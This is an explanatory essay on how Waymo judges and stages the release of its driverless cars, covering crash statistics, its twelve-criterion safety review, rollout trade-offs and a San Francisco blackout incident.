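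Using evidence from earlier cities is legitimate, within limits. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an online discussion of RAND's calculation, one researcher pointed out that Kalra and Paddock had assumed nothing about a car except its mileage, whereas nobody would put a car on the road without good reasons to think it safe. He and his colleagues found that confidence in a car after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how much confidence there was before. When Waymo enters a sixth city, much of that earlier confidence comes from its record in the first five.

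Waymo's record in five cities is least useful as evidence where a new city differs most from them. Waymo acknowledges that none of the five gets appreciable snow, so neither its own record nor that of human drivers there covers winter driving. The record, though good evidence for Tampa on a dry day, is therefore much weaker evidence for Denver in January.

Koopman (2025) objected more broadly in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the surroundings could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases, so a good average could mask a dangerous new version for a while. The long-term trend is somewhat reassuring, though it does not guarantee that the next update will be harmless. At 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and the figure had barely changed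 264 million miles and many updates later.

Koopman also warned that companies can choose a comparison that makes them look good. The choice of comparison is already an issue in New York, where a group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's rate of serious crashes is significantly higher than that of the city's taxis and other hired cars. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Professional drivers are a fair standard for a robotaxi, but Waymo says it cannot find public data good enough to make that comparison itself. Impact NYC's claim is still hard to believe given Waymo's figures of about one serious crash per 90 million miles, though the group may have counted serious crashes differently.

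### How Waymo approves a release

Mileage cannot show that a new version is safe before anyone has driven it, so Waymo relies on a review. Nine of its employees describe the review in a paper, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. The company applies it before important software updates, new areas and new vehicles, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). It has twelve criteria:

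| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faulty parts, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance | Dangerous situations that other people cause, compared with how an alert, sober driver would respond |
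| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | How often cars stop improperly, get stranded or delay others |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations likely to cause grave injuries, including how often new kinds turn up |
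| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible result |
| Risk management | Remaining differences between what the car should do and what it is likely to do |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the service, with the power to suspend it |

Each method has a specialist who reports to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's safety board. The board decides whether and how to release the software. It can exclude a difficult condition such as dense fog, introduce the new version to part of the fleet at a time, and cap the fleet's total miles. It can also allow more miles in some cities than in others. In an example from Favarò and colleagues, the same software may be approved for a certain intensity of rain everywhere, but the board may allow fewer miles in a city where less predictable weather makes the risk greater.

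The board weighs the twelve criteria together, and one poor result does not usually decide the outcome. But single events have blocked a release or restricted an existing service.

This is a staged plan because each step depends on a condition. But the paper gives no numerical targets, because Favarò and colleagues think the industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo's conditions may be strict, but outsiders cannot use them to predict the rollout. A Denver resident, for example, cannot find out what the cars must achieve before they may drive in snow, or check whether they have achieved it.

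The missing numbers also make failures hard to interpret. Waymo was already checking for blocked traffic and broken traffic laws when its cars obstructed fire trucks and drove past stopped school buses. Either the tests missed these faults or the targets allowed for them, and the published criteria do not show which. The field monitoring did work in one respect, since Waymo restricted its service on the day a flood carried off a car in San Antonio and decided on a recall within four days.

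### What stages cost

The most obvious drawback of opening in stages is that many people have to wait, including some who need the cars most. Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode through Austin alone in a Google prototype in 2015. Other blind people in Austin could not hail a driverless Waymo until March 2025, and those in small towns or in the snowy north mostly still cannot. Waymo deliberately makes access unequal by giving fewer miles to cities it understands less well. Favarò and colleagues insist that the aim is not to disfavour anywhere, but a person left waiting may not see much difference. A staged rollout also exposes pedestrians and drivers in the first cities to unknown faults before anyone else.

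Delay also leads to more injuries if the cars are safer than human drivers. When its fleet was driving a little over four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. At that rate, delaying a fleet of that size by a year would mean about 45 more such crashes. Waymo also cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than humans would prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

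This is a strong argument against waiting for perfection, but a weaker one against a staged rollout. Nobody could have known in 2018 that Waymo's cars would have so few crashes, and the company found out through the early stages. Comparing crashes per mile also somewhat overstates a taxi's safety benefit, because taxis drive extra miles without passengers. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California in the summer of 2026 carried no passenger, so someone who takes a Waymo instead of a private car causes almost twice as much driving as the trip itself requires. Per trip, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 66% instead of 82%. That is still a large benefit, and delay still means more injuries.

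Opening city by city also offers little protection against faults that every car shares, as Cruise's national shutdown showed. Waymo therefore also stages each software release, so that a new version reaches only part of the fleet at first. A fault that appears within days should then show up while few cars have it, but a rare fault can reach all the cities before it causes any harm.

Some problems appear only when the fleet is large. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. In December, its cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked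 intersections. A fleet of a hundred cars might not have revealed the problem in the same blackout. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that lets the cars proceed more decisively when the power is out.
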